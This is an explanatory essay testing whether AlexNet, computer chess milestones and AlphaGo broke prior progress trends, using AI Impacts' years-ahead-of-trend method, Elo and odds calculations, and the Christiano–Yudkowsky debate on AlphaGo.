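# Were AlphaGo and other AI landmarks sudden jumps? Testing chess, Go and benchmark trends for discontinuities

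## How a jump in progress is measured in years

In the study of technological progress, a discontinuity is an abrupt advance far beyond what one would have predicted by extrapolating the past trend. Several famous events in artificial intelligence look like candidates. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-labelling contest by a wide margin, and in 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Steady progress can also produce famous events, so testing whether one of them broke the trend requires a record of earlier progress and a way to compare the new result with it.

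AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, built such a method. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains why the group cares about jumps on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). A jump could give one party a decisive advantage over everyone else, or make a single deployment matter more than all the others. It also affects what researchers should do now. If progress is smooth, they can ask when present trends will reach human level, but the prospect of a jump makes warning and preparation more urgent. The group therefore studied ships, bridges, explosives and telegraphs. The frequency of jumps in those technologies gives a base rate, a starting estimate that evidence about AI itself can raise or lower.

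### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of trend it came. It calls a jump of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and one of at least 100 years a large discontinuity, and it does not count jumps of less than ten years as discontinuities.

Researchers first choose a metric, and they have considerable freedom in doing so. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of the cotton gin, where one could track cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, worker injuries, or the number of gins in use. The group preferred metrics that people cared about and for which it could find data. It rejected those likely to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. It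 also excluded the moment when a metric first rises from zero, because any increase from zero would count as infinitely many years of progress.

The next step is to find the best figure known at each date, called the record value. The researchers used the low end when a source gave a range, and if they knew only that an advance happened between 2010 and 2015, they dated it 2015.

The next step is to decide what the past trend was. AI Impacts treated progress as linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year) unless the data very clearly followed some other curve, and it leaned toward exponential in ambiguous cases. This choice can affect the result more than any other. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the SS Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against a linear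 or exponential trend, the ship was around 400 years early. But the Royal Navy warships used as the baseline had grown along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a finite date, and measured against that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

The past rate is the average between the first and last points of whatever stretch the researchers chose, with no line of best fit. They let a faster trend begin only at its third point, so one surprising record does not change the forecast but two in a row do. The rest is arithmetic:

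years ahead of trend = (new record − previous record) ÷ past rate per year − years since the previous record

In an example from AI Impacts, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since five years have passed, the development is 95 years ahead of trend, just short of the large class. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. At a growth rate of a third of a percent a year, which also adds two units in the first year, going from 600 to 800 would take about 86 years, so the development would be 81 years ahead.

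Because AI Impacts' measure subtracts the elapsed years, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once scores zero. A sudden step counts only to the extent that it exceeds the old trend line. Stepwise progress may be common. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Sood and Tellis, who followed 14 technologies and found steps with intervals of limited improvement between them.

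A jump of many years can also mean little if the earlier record is too sparse or erratic to support a particular forecast. A researcher therefore judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from a well-established trend, and the group calls those that did "robust". For instance, argon flashes in 1943 put the intensity of artificial light roughly 1,000 years ahead of trend, but Grace judged that the jump was not robust.

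### AlexNet worked through

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. An annual contest that began in 2010 used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A program could give five labels for each test image, and its error rate was the share of images for which none was right. AlexNet was the 2012 entry of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives the best error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. ImageNet's official results page (2012) gives the same figure for 2012 and also lists 15.3% for a version that the Toronto team trained on extra images.

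The raw error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in the first year, the only year in the past trend. The next year, with AlexNet, it fell by 9.4 points. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of trend, which AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* rounds to three.

But we have little reason to expect an error rate to fall in a straight line. AI Impacts points out that cutting it from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, even though both remove one percentage point. The group therefore repeated the calculation using the logarithm of the error rate, where equal steps are equal percentage cuts, and using its reciprocal, which is the average number of images per mistake.

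| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years of progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error rate (base 2) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal (images per mistake) | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These are the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts reports. The figures for the version with extra training images are slightly higher, at 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years, but still under ten.

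AlexNet's baseline has only two earlier points, the minimum that AI Impacts requires for a trend. A straight line, an exponential and many other curves can all pass through two points, so we cannot tell from the data which row of the table is right, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve "entirely ambiguous". One year's change is also an unreliable estimate of a yearly rate. The runner-up in 2012, still using the older methods, got 26.2% wrong, slightly worse than the winner of 2011. If this means the older methods had stalled, their 2.4-point improvement can be spread over two years instead of one, which halves the past rate. Compared with the record as it otherwise stood in 2012, AlexNet is then 7.8 years ahead on the raw error rate, just over 10 on the logarithm and about 13 on the reciprocal. AI Impacts uses only earlier records, so this is not its calculation, but it is a fair reading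 of the same contest, and it puts AlexNet in the moderate class on two of the three measures. The baseline does support the weaker claim that AlexNet was nowhere near a hundred-year jump on any of these readings.

No program in 2012 could have been ten years ahead of trend on the raw error rate. Labelling every image correctly would have cut the error rate by 25.8 percentage points. That is 10.75 years of progress at the old rate, or 9.75 years ahead of trend after subtracting the one year of progress already expected. To be ten years ahead, a program would have needed an error rate of about 9.7% if progress is measured on the logarithm of the error rate, or about 13.3% if it is measured on the reciprocal.

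Ten years is a sensible threshold for ships or bridges, whose records go back centuries, but a lead of three to six years is large in a contest that was two years old. People in the field treated it that way. The organisers call 2012 "a turning point", and the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, the family AlexNet belongs to, in which layers of small filters scan the whole image for patterns.

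The fast pace also continued after AlexNet. The best error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, successive yearly cuts of 29%, 43% and 47%. The cut was 9% in the year before AlexNet and 36% in the year of AlexNet. Given the results through 2015, AlexNet looks more like the first year of a change of slope, a lasting change in the rate of progress, than an isolated jump.

### What the wider search found

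AlexNet was one of 21 case studies, which together covered 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred or more. The researchers counted 88 jumps in all, of which only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events lie behind those 14:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
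- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the strength of TNT per unit of weight to twice its strength, and in 1945 nuclear weapons reached around 4,500 times. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, image labelling and chess program ratings, had a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

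Jumps also tended to occur alongside changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which that rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump suggests that more fast progress will follow.

All these proportions overstate how often technology jumps, because most trends entered the sample only after somebody suspected them of jumping. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, then pursued those for which they could find data. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on the frequency of discontinuities in similar trends. However, the group examined some trends for only part of their history, so it may have missed jumps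 outside those periods.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, avoids this selection effect by using a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind, 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology. Sempere judged that 12 of the 50 had a big discontinuity, usually after little more than reading the Wikipedia entry, and guessed that a third of the 12 would prove large and robust on closer study. That gives 8%, compared with 32% of the trends in AI Impacts' sample. AI Impacts had examined eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, which gives the guess of a third a little support. The comparison is rough because Sempere counted whole technologies and AI Impacts counted metrics.

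One commenter on Sempere's post rejected the entire exercise, arguing that with enough archival digging and hindsight, a researcher can make almost any development look continuous on some graph, however sudden it was for the people it affected. This is a good reason to distrust a metric chosen after the event. The objection is weaker when people were already watching the metric and competing on it, as they were with ImageNet.

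Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the results as AI Impacts intended, drawing on them for a fairly low base rate of jumps in AI progress. It adds that a large enough paradigm shift could make AI unlike the earlier cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) looks at statistical models of past AI benchmark scores and similarly concludes that sudden large improvements seem unlikely, though the evidence is very limited.

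Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a product's features than in trends that tracked its performance. AI Impacts defined features as qualities that are good to have but are not the product's purpose (the size of a ship), and performance measures as those that come close to that purpose (cotton ginned per person per day). Thirteen of the 16 feature trends had a jump of at least ten years, compared with two of the six performance trends, and none of the jumps in performance was large. Six trends is a small sample, and Grace notes that outsiders may be better at spotting jumps in some kinds of trend, which would fill the sample with jumpy examples of those kinds.

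There is an economic reason, however, to expect the value people get from a technology to rise more smoothly than its technical measures. When people expect a large payoff from an advance, they put effort into it until the cost offsets much of the gain. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a vast jump in energy per kilogram of explosive but, as far as AI Impacts could tell from weak evidence, no clear jump in cost-effectiveness.

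### Elo ratings

A game-playing program exists to win games, so its playing strength is about as close to its purpose as a metric can get. The usual measure is the Elo rating, a score in which the difference between two players predicts their results against each other. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, set out the system for chess. If D is player A's rating minus player B's, then

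A's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316 and the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.316, or 0.76, so the stronger player should take about 76 points from 100 games. The 400 is a convention. A course note from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) traces it to Elo's wish that 200 points, the width of a class in the older American system, should mean an expected score of roughly 75%.

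Because the formula uses only the difference between ratings, a lead of 100 points predicts the same result between two beginners as between two champions. It is therefore natural to fit a straight line to ratings over time and use it to express a jump in years. The zero point is arbitrary because, as *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) notes, adding the same constant to every rating changes no prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it, so a program's rating from games against other programs is not directly comparable with a grandmaster's.

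The Elo formula is an approximation even within a single pool of players. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, tested it on about 2.1 million games between people and nearly 100,000 between strong programs. Against much higher-rated opponents, people did somewhat better than the formula predicts, while programs did worse. A given rating gap between two programs can therefore mean a larger gap in results than the formula implies.

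## Chess ratings and the jump of 2008

From 1984 to 2023 the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF in Swedish) rated chess programs by playing them against one another on standard computers. The games ran at tournament speed, which *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019) gives as two hours for the first 40 moves. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the top program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. AI Impacts took these ratings from Wikipedia without checking them and assumed a linear trend in Elo.

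The top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3502 in 2018, an average of 55 points a year. The only jump AI Impacts thought notable came in 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. That jump equaled four years of progress, well short of the ten-year threshold.

Between 1984 and 2007 the top rating rose from 1631 to 2935, or 56.7 points a year. Deep Rybka 3 ended 2008 at 3238, 303 points above the 2007 figure. That is 5.3 years of progress in one year, which put the program 4.3 years ahead of trend. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) starts the trend in 1985 and gets about 50 points a year, which would put the program five years ahead. To be ten years ahead, Deep Rybka 3 would have needed a rating of about 3559, which no year-end leader reached until 2020.

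### What caused the jump

SSDF changed its test computers in the same year. It moved from PCs with a single 1.2 GHz processor to machines with four cores, twice the clock speed and a 64-bit operating system. Grace reports that the change raised the average program's rating by 120 points. But ratings on two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, also jumped when Rybka 3 arrived, and neither list had changed its hardware. The SSDF jump was roughly 120 points bigger than theirs, so Grace concluded that the new program and the new computers had each produced a large jump.

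SSDF later tested Deep Rybka 3 on the old computer as well. The ratings in ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* allow a more direct comparison:

| Program | Old computer | New computer | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 | 2925 | not listed | |
| Deep Rybka 3 | 3066 | 3227 | 161 |
| Fritz 11 | 2919 | 3085 | 166 |
| Deep Shredder 11 | 2913 | 3043 | 130 |

On the old computer, Deep Rybka 3 was 141 points stronger than the previous Rybka. Moving it to the new computer added another 161. The software gain of 141 points is uncertain because Deep Rybka 3 played only 190 games on the old computer. Combining the error margins of the two ratings gives a range of about 85 to 197 points. Schüle (2008) put Rybka 3 around 80 points above its predecessor on the *CEGT* list for slow games.

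The 141 software points should be compared with a software-only trend, because faster computers contributed to the full trend of 57 points a year. The leaders from 2001 to 2007 all ran on the same type of computer, so the top rating's rise of 38 points a year over that period came from software alone. Against that rate, 141 points is 2.7 years ahead of trend. Grace's rough estimate that hardware accounts for half of all progress in chess gives a software trend of 28 points a year, which puts Rybka four years ahead. So the software jump was real, and about as large in years as the one AI Impacts measured. The hardware jump came mostly from SSDF's schedule. Computers had been getting faster all along, but the list took in seven years of that improvement at once.

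The split between software and hardware also depends on which computer is used to measure it. If the old Rybka had gained the average 120 points from the new computer, it would have reached 3045, and the new version would have been 182 points stronger rather than 141. For this reason, Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* separates the contributions of better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed testing an old and a new program on both old and new hardware to tell them apart.

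The blogger hippke ran part of that test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), which compared versions of the chess program Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. A good home computer had become about eight times faster in between, but the old version needed 32 times as much computing to match the new one. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three. hippke estimates that hardware explains 30–50% of the gain. The range is wide because the two versions are 379 rating points apart on CCRL's list but 631 apart in Stockfish's tests against itself, which exaggerate differences. All of hippke's games were fast, so the split might differ at tournament speed.

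After 2008 the top SSDF rating barely moved for five years, and in 2013 it stood at 3241, slightly below the pre-2008 trend. Rybka had brought several years of progress forward without changing the long-run rate, whereas progress on ImageNet stayed fast after AlexNet. Some of the plateau may come from SSDF's choice of programs, since Grace names Houdini as the top-rated program of 2013, but Houdini never appears among SSDF's year-end leaders.

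### Deep Blue and the overtaking of human players

The series omits the most famous event in computer chess, the 3½ to 2½ win by IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. IBM's *Deep Blue* describes a machine with 32 processors working in parallel, whereas SSDF tested programs on ordinary computers. The top program on SSDF's list at the end of 1997 was HIARCS 6.0, rated 2418.

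We can roughly estimate Deep Blue's rating from its match against Kasparov. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* gives Kasparov's rating before the match as 2820. Under the Elo formula, Deep Blue's 58% score implies a performance rating about 58 points higher, or 2878. That is 541 points above SSDF's 1996 leader and would be around eight years ahead of trend, which is the biggest jump in the series but still less than ten years.

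I would not put much weight on that figure, because it rests on only six games. Had Kasparov won the last game instead of losing it, the same calculation would give 2762. The two ratings also come from different pools. SSDF calibrated its list against human players, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page, SSDF lowered its ratings by 100 points in August 2000, which is nearly two years of progress. Deep Blue also came from a line of special-purpose machines. Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the best chess computers of the 1980s and 1990s relied on custom hardware, so part of the lead over home computers existed before Deep Blue. Grace looked at estimates that included Deep Blue and several of its predecessors, and judged progress smooth from the 1960s until about 2008.

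On SSDF's scale, computers passed people nine years later. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. It notes that winning one match does not establish a higher rating. The 2006 date is also uncertain, because the 51-point margin is half the size of the correction made in 2000. Progress in 2006 was close to normal, with the top rating rising by 94 points, or 0.7 years ahead of trend.

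### AlphaZero and neural networks

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish in 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) estimated AlphaZero's rating from games at one second a move, anchored to a published rating for Stockfish. AI Impacts reads the result off a small graph as just below 3500. SSDF never tested AlphaZero, but 3500 would have been 134 points above SSDF's 2016 leader and about 1.5 years ahead of trend. Critics of the match conditions complained, among other things, that Stockfish had to spend a fixed minute on every move and could not save time for difficult positions.

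Stockfish itself began using neural networks to judge positions with version 12 in 2020, but they made little difference on this list. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) rates Stockfish 11 at 3529 and Stockfish 12 at 3547 on the same computer, and the error margins are wider than the gap. The top year-end rating rose from 3529 in 2019 to 3573 in 2020, then by only 13 points over the next three years. The leader at the end of 2023 was Lc0, a neural-network program running on a graphics card, at 3586.

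The SSDF series stopped at the end of 2023, and Our World in Data (2026), which uses the same series, has no later figures. The average gain was 50 points a year over the whole 39 years, but 17 points a year from 2018 to 2023.

### Elo or odds?

The absence of large jumps in chess might be an artifact of the Elo scale, since a straight line on one scale can be a steep curve on another. The computer scientist Ed Felten encountered this problem in 2018. In an earlier Princeton CITP post, he had used a graph of chess ratings to argue that exponential growth in computing power and algorithms had produced only linear growth in skill. His data came from Eckersley and Nasser's *AI metrics*, which drew partly on SSDF's own history, so the graph is not independent evidence of a steady trend.

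Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, agreed that exponentiating every rating gives a second scale, which he calls ExpElo. ExpElo predicts the same results as Elo but calculates them from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate. One commenter replied that we can only learn from games who is better than whom, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

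For measuring jumps, however, the two scales agree. Take a player's odds to be its expected score divided by its opponent's. A lead of D points means odds of 10^(D/400), so a gain of 50 points multiplies the odds by 10^(0.125), or 1.3335. A steady 50 points a year is therefore the same trend as odds growing by a third every year. Rybka's 303 points multiplied the odds by 5.72. At 50 points a year, the two calculations are:

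Elo: 303 ÷ 50 = 6.06 years of progress

odds: log 5.72 ÷ log 1.3335 = 6.06 years of progress

Both put Rybka about five years ahead of trend after subtracting the year that passed. Any change of scale that keeps the players in the same order gives the same result. It moves the new record and the trend curve together, so the curve would still have reached the record on the same date.

Converting the ratings to odds and still fitting a straight line gives a different answer. Measured against the 1984 leader, the odds were about 1,820 to 1 in 2007 and 10,400 to 1 in 2008. They had risen by an average of 79 a year up to 2007, so the 2008 gain of nearly 8,600 would be about 108 years ahead of trend, a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. But a straight line fits the odds badly. After 23 years of perfectly steady Elo progress, the next ordinary year would appear 6.7 years ahead. AlexNet's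 baseline has only two points, but chess has more than twenty years of data, enough to establish the shape of the curve, and the data favour a straight line in Elo.

### The ceiling

Elo ratings cannot rise forever, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten gives the example of a player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves in games of 50 moves. This player errs about once every two games, so plays perfectly in about half of them. Against a perfect opponent, it would average half a point in those games and so score at least 25% overall, even if it lost all the others. That score would put its rating at most 200 points below the opponent's. Felten used research by Regan and others on the error rates of strong programs to estimate that perfect play would rate around 3600, and predicted that ratings would level off within a few years.

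On SSDF's list they did. Higher ratings on other lists don't refute the estimate, since each list sets its own zero point. Chessdom's *New record* reports Stockfish at 3707 in the ratings of a major computer championship, and Pohl rated Stockfish 19 at 3905 in November 2026. He calls his scale "Celo" because he thinks realistic human Elo numbers no longer exist for programs this strong.

Test results suggest that chess engines can still improve somewhat, at least in fast games. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder played a January 2026 version of Stockfish against strong rivals in 27,000 games. Stockfish won 33%, drew 62% and lost 5%. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as almost everyone believes, the loser of each decisive game made a mistake, unless the game started from a lost position. AI Impacts wrote in 2020 that it knew of no particular upper bound on chess performance.

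If perfect play would rate about 3600 on SSDF's list, though, that ceiling limits what we can learn about jumps from the later part of the series. Once Deep Rybka 3 had reached 3238, only 362 points remained, or six to seven years of progress at the usual rate, so no later program could have been ten years ahead of trend. By 2016 the leader stood at 3366, and even if AlphaZero had played perfectly the following year, it would have been only 3.3 years ahead.

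## How far AlphaGo stood above the Go trend

AI Impacts included chess among its 21 case studies, but not Go. It studied Go separately in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), which estimated that programs took more than 30 years, from before 1987 to 2017, to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human players. They could have made that progress steadily or mostly at the end, so the estimate does not show whether AlphaGo was a jump.

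The most detailed estimate comes from a 2021 conversation between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about whether AI will advance gradually or in leaps. Christiano first put AlphaGo's final version five or six years ahead of trend, then raised his estimate to about ten. In 2016, Yudkowsky had called AlphaGo a jump of at least a decade.

### The trend before AlphaGo

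Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong amateurs. Professionals have a separate dan scale with smaller gaps between ranks. A difference of one amateur rank is worth about one stone, which originally meant the advantage of one extra move at the start of the game.

Grace found in 2013 that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. The early evidence is thin. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, a computer Go tournament, played strong young human players with a handicap in the program's favour. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change during another three. Better data come from KGS, an online server where programs earn ranks by playing people. A version of the program Zen gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013.

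The long-run rate may have been lower, at about 0.7 ranks a year. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, puts Handtalk, the leading program of 1997, at about 6 kyu, based on three handicap games. Zen reached 5 dan in 2011, a gain of ten ranks in 14 years.

Grace also found that doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, though the gain shrank as programs got stronger. This would mean that about half of all progress came from faster computers. Most of the programs were written by individuals, pairs or university groups.

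### The ratings

AlphaGo combined the tree search that earlier programs used with two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate who was winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) rated it against the strongest commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated three later versions. The last, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself.

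| Program | Date | Elo rating | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 version | 1929 | 32 CPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5185 | 4 TPUs |

CPUs are ordinary processors, GPUs are graphics chips that also run neural networks well, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. Fan Hui was the European champion and a 2-dan professional.

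The highest ratings are the least certain. A program that trains against itself can learn to beat its own earlier versions by more than it would beat other opponents. To keep this from making AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high, DeepMind's researchers included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation. But only the first two versions played in those matches, so the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero is based on games between programs.

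According to *Truth from Zero* (2017), AlphaGo Zero's rating is more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Under the Elo formula, a top professional would win about one game in 5,600 against it, a rate no match is long enough to check. Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, but a program with a lead of about 520 points would have a 5% chance of such a streak. The streak therefore doesn't confirm the lead of more than 1,100 points that Master's rating implies.

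### Christiano's estimate

Christiano compared AlphaGo's final version with what he called the 2012 system. He referred to the final version as AlphaZero, but the paper he cited describes the earlier AlphaGo Zero. He put the gain at about 3,200 points and the earlier rate of progress at 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead of trend

He attributed at least two of those years to better hardware and some of the rest to inflated ratings, which suggested 7 to 9 years. His best guess was still about ten, the threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

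The 3,200 points roughly match the 3,256-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone. But DeepMind tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. If the baseline rating belongs to 2015, only two years had passed, and AlphaGo Zero was further ahead of the trend. In 2016, Silver and colleagues equated one amateur rank with about 230 points, which would make the past rate of one stone a year worth about 230 points rather than 200.

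| Date given to Crazy Stone's rating | Years ahead at 200 points a year | Years ahead at 230 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| 2015 | 14.3 | 12.2 |

Subtracting Christiano's two years for hardware leaves about 7 to 12 years. At the slower historical rate of 0.7 ranks (roughly 160 points) a year, every figure in the table would rise by at least four years.

Inflated ratings would have the opposite effect, making the jump look too large. Stockfish's gain in chess was about 1.7 times as large in tests against itself as on an independent list. If the same ratio applied to Go, AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee would shrink from 1,446 points to about 870, and the first figure in the table would fall from 11.3 years to 8.4. The ratio may be different in Go, but an error this large would put AlphaGo Zero below the ten-year threshold.

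Adjusting for hardware also takes more than subtracting two years. As in chess, the old trend already included faster computers, so the subtraction is fair only if it covers computing power beyond the usual growth. Christiano did not say whether it does. If his two years (400 points) cover all the added hardware, the remaining 2,856 points should be compared with a software-only trend. Assuming software contributed half of the trend's 200 points a year, AlphaGo Zero would be more than 23 years ahead.

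His figure for the version that beat Fan Hui was much smaller. Programs had reached 4 or 5 amateur dan in 2012, and he judged AlphaGo Fan to be four or five stones stronger about four years later, with one stone due to hardware. That was roughly in line with the trend. On DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Fan was 1,215 points above Crazy Stone, or 6.1 years of progress at 200 points a year. That puts it about three years ahead of the trend if Crazy Stone's rating belongs to 2012, and six if it belongs to 2015. Christiano later conceded that he had understated how much of the gap came from reaching Lee Sedol's level.

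The ten-year figure comes from treating the whole AlphaGo series as one jump, but AI Impacts' method measures each record against the one before it. Relative to a trend of 200 points a year, AlphaGo Lee was 2.6 years ahead, Master 4.8 and Zero 0.9. After two surprising records in a row, AI Impacts would have switched to a much steeper trend, so Master and Zero would not have counted as ahead. By that method, Go's trend became steeper, starting with a jump of three to six years.

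### Hardware, data and effort

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in early 2016 that the old trend was the wrong comparison because amateurs and small teams had produced it on modest computers. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, and its largest test configuration used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs. The version that played Fan Hui used 176 GPUs and 1,202 CPUs. Brundage thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead on reported performance, but he did not find it obvious that AlphaGo departed from a trend properly adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

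The hardware used during games explains only a small part of the gain. On a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo rated 2890, which is 961 points above Crazy Stone. Running it on a cluster with 22 times as many GPUs added 250 points, about one stone. Brundage noted that AlphaGo rated around 2200 on the smallest hardware DeepMind tested, which is still above Crazy Stone.

Software also accounts for much of the later improvement. Master rated 1,119 points higher than AlphaGo Lee while running on 4 TPUs instead of 48. In 2017, Silver and colleagues tested how much the network's design contributed by training old and new designs on the same games and giving them the same search. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition, added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these gains equal six years of progress at the old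 rate.

The adjustments for hardware during play leave out the computing used in training, which for AlphaGo Zero involved 29 million games against itself over 40 days. Brundage also pointed to the data, since AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games. He wrote that nobody could tell how much those games had helped until DeepMind trained a version without them. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without them, and it was stronger than all the other versions.

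Brundage also argued that rivals were improving quickly for the same reason, the use of deep neural networks. Programmers began to consider these networks for Go in late 2014, according to computer-go.info. Facebook's darkfmcts3 had gained two or three dan within months to reach 5 dan on KGS, and an experimental Zen with neural networks briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. The best rank for the programs in DeepMind's tournament was 6 dan, so using the experimental Zen as the baseline would reduce AlphaGo's lead by about one stone, or one year.

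Christiano also argued that fast progress was possible in Go because so few people had invested in it. This is a convincing explanation of the jump, but anyone who extended the 2013 trend would still have been wrong by years. The explanation is more useful for judging where to expect other jumps, since a newcomer to a well-funded field is less able to multiply the total effort.

### Yudkowsky's case for a larger break

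In January 2016, just after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote that the win came at least a decade faster than trend, and he attributed this claim to DeepMind's paper. In that paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought the feat was "at least a decade away", which describes expectations and not a measured trend. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey behind the paper's statement, which seemed to rest on individual opinions such as that of Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone.

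Later versions of AlphaGo strengthened his case. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that in two years Go programs had gone from not coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond any human. He said that a simpler design had done this while discarding centuries of human knowledge of the game, and that one laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else without a market of specialised components to draw on. He added that he had lost money betting against such speed.

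From 2011 to 2015, Go programs played at about the level of the strongest amateurs, and leaving out those years makes the rise look more abrupt than it was. In a 2025 online exchange about the history of computer Go, one participant said Go programs went instantly from useless as training opponents to far better than any human. Another replied that Zen was stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists by 2011 and probably useful by 2014 even to people preparing to become professionals. The same commenter thought Lee Sedol could probably have beaten the October 2015 version of AlphaGo, and Lee won one of his five games against AlphaGo in March 2016.

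In 2021 Yudkowsky also objected to measuring progress in handicap stones. He said that Elo was the obvious metric and that somebody could have searched afterwards for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what the chess graph would look like if it measured progress in pawn handicaps. He also doubted that programs had really been 5 dan under normal playing conditions, and thought that going from 5 dan to the top professional rank in four years was an enormous leap.

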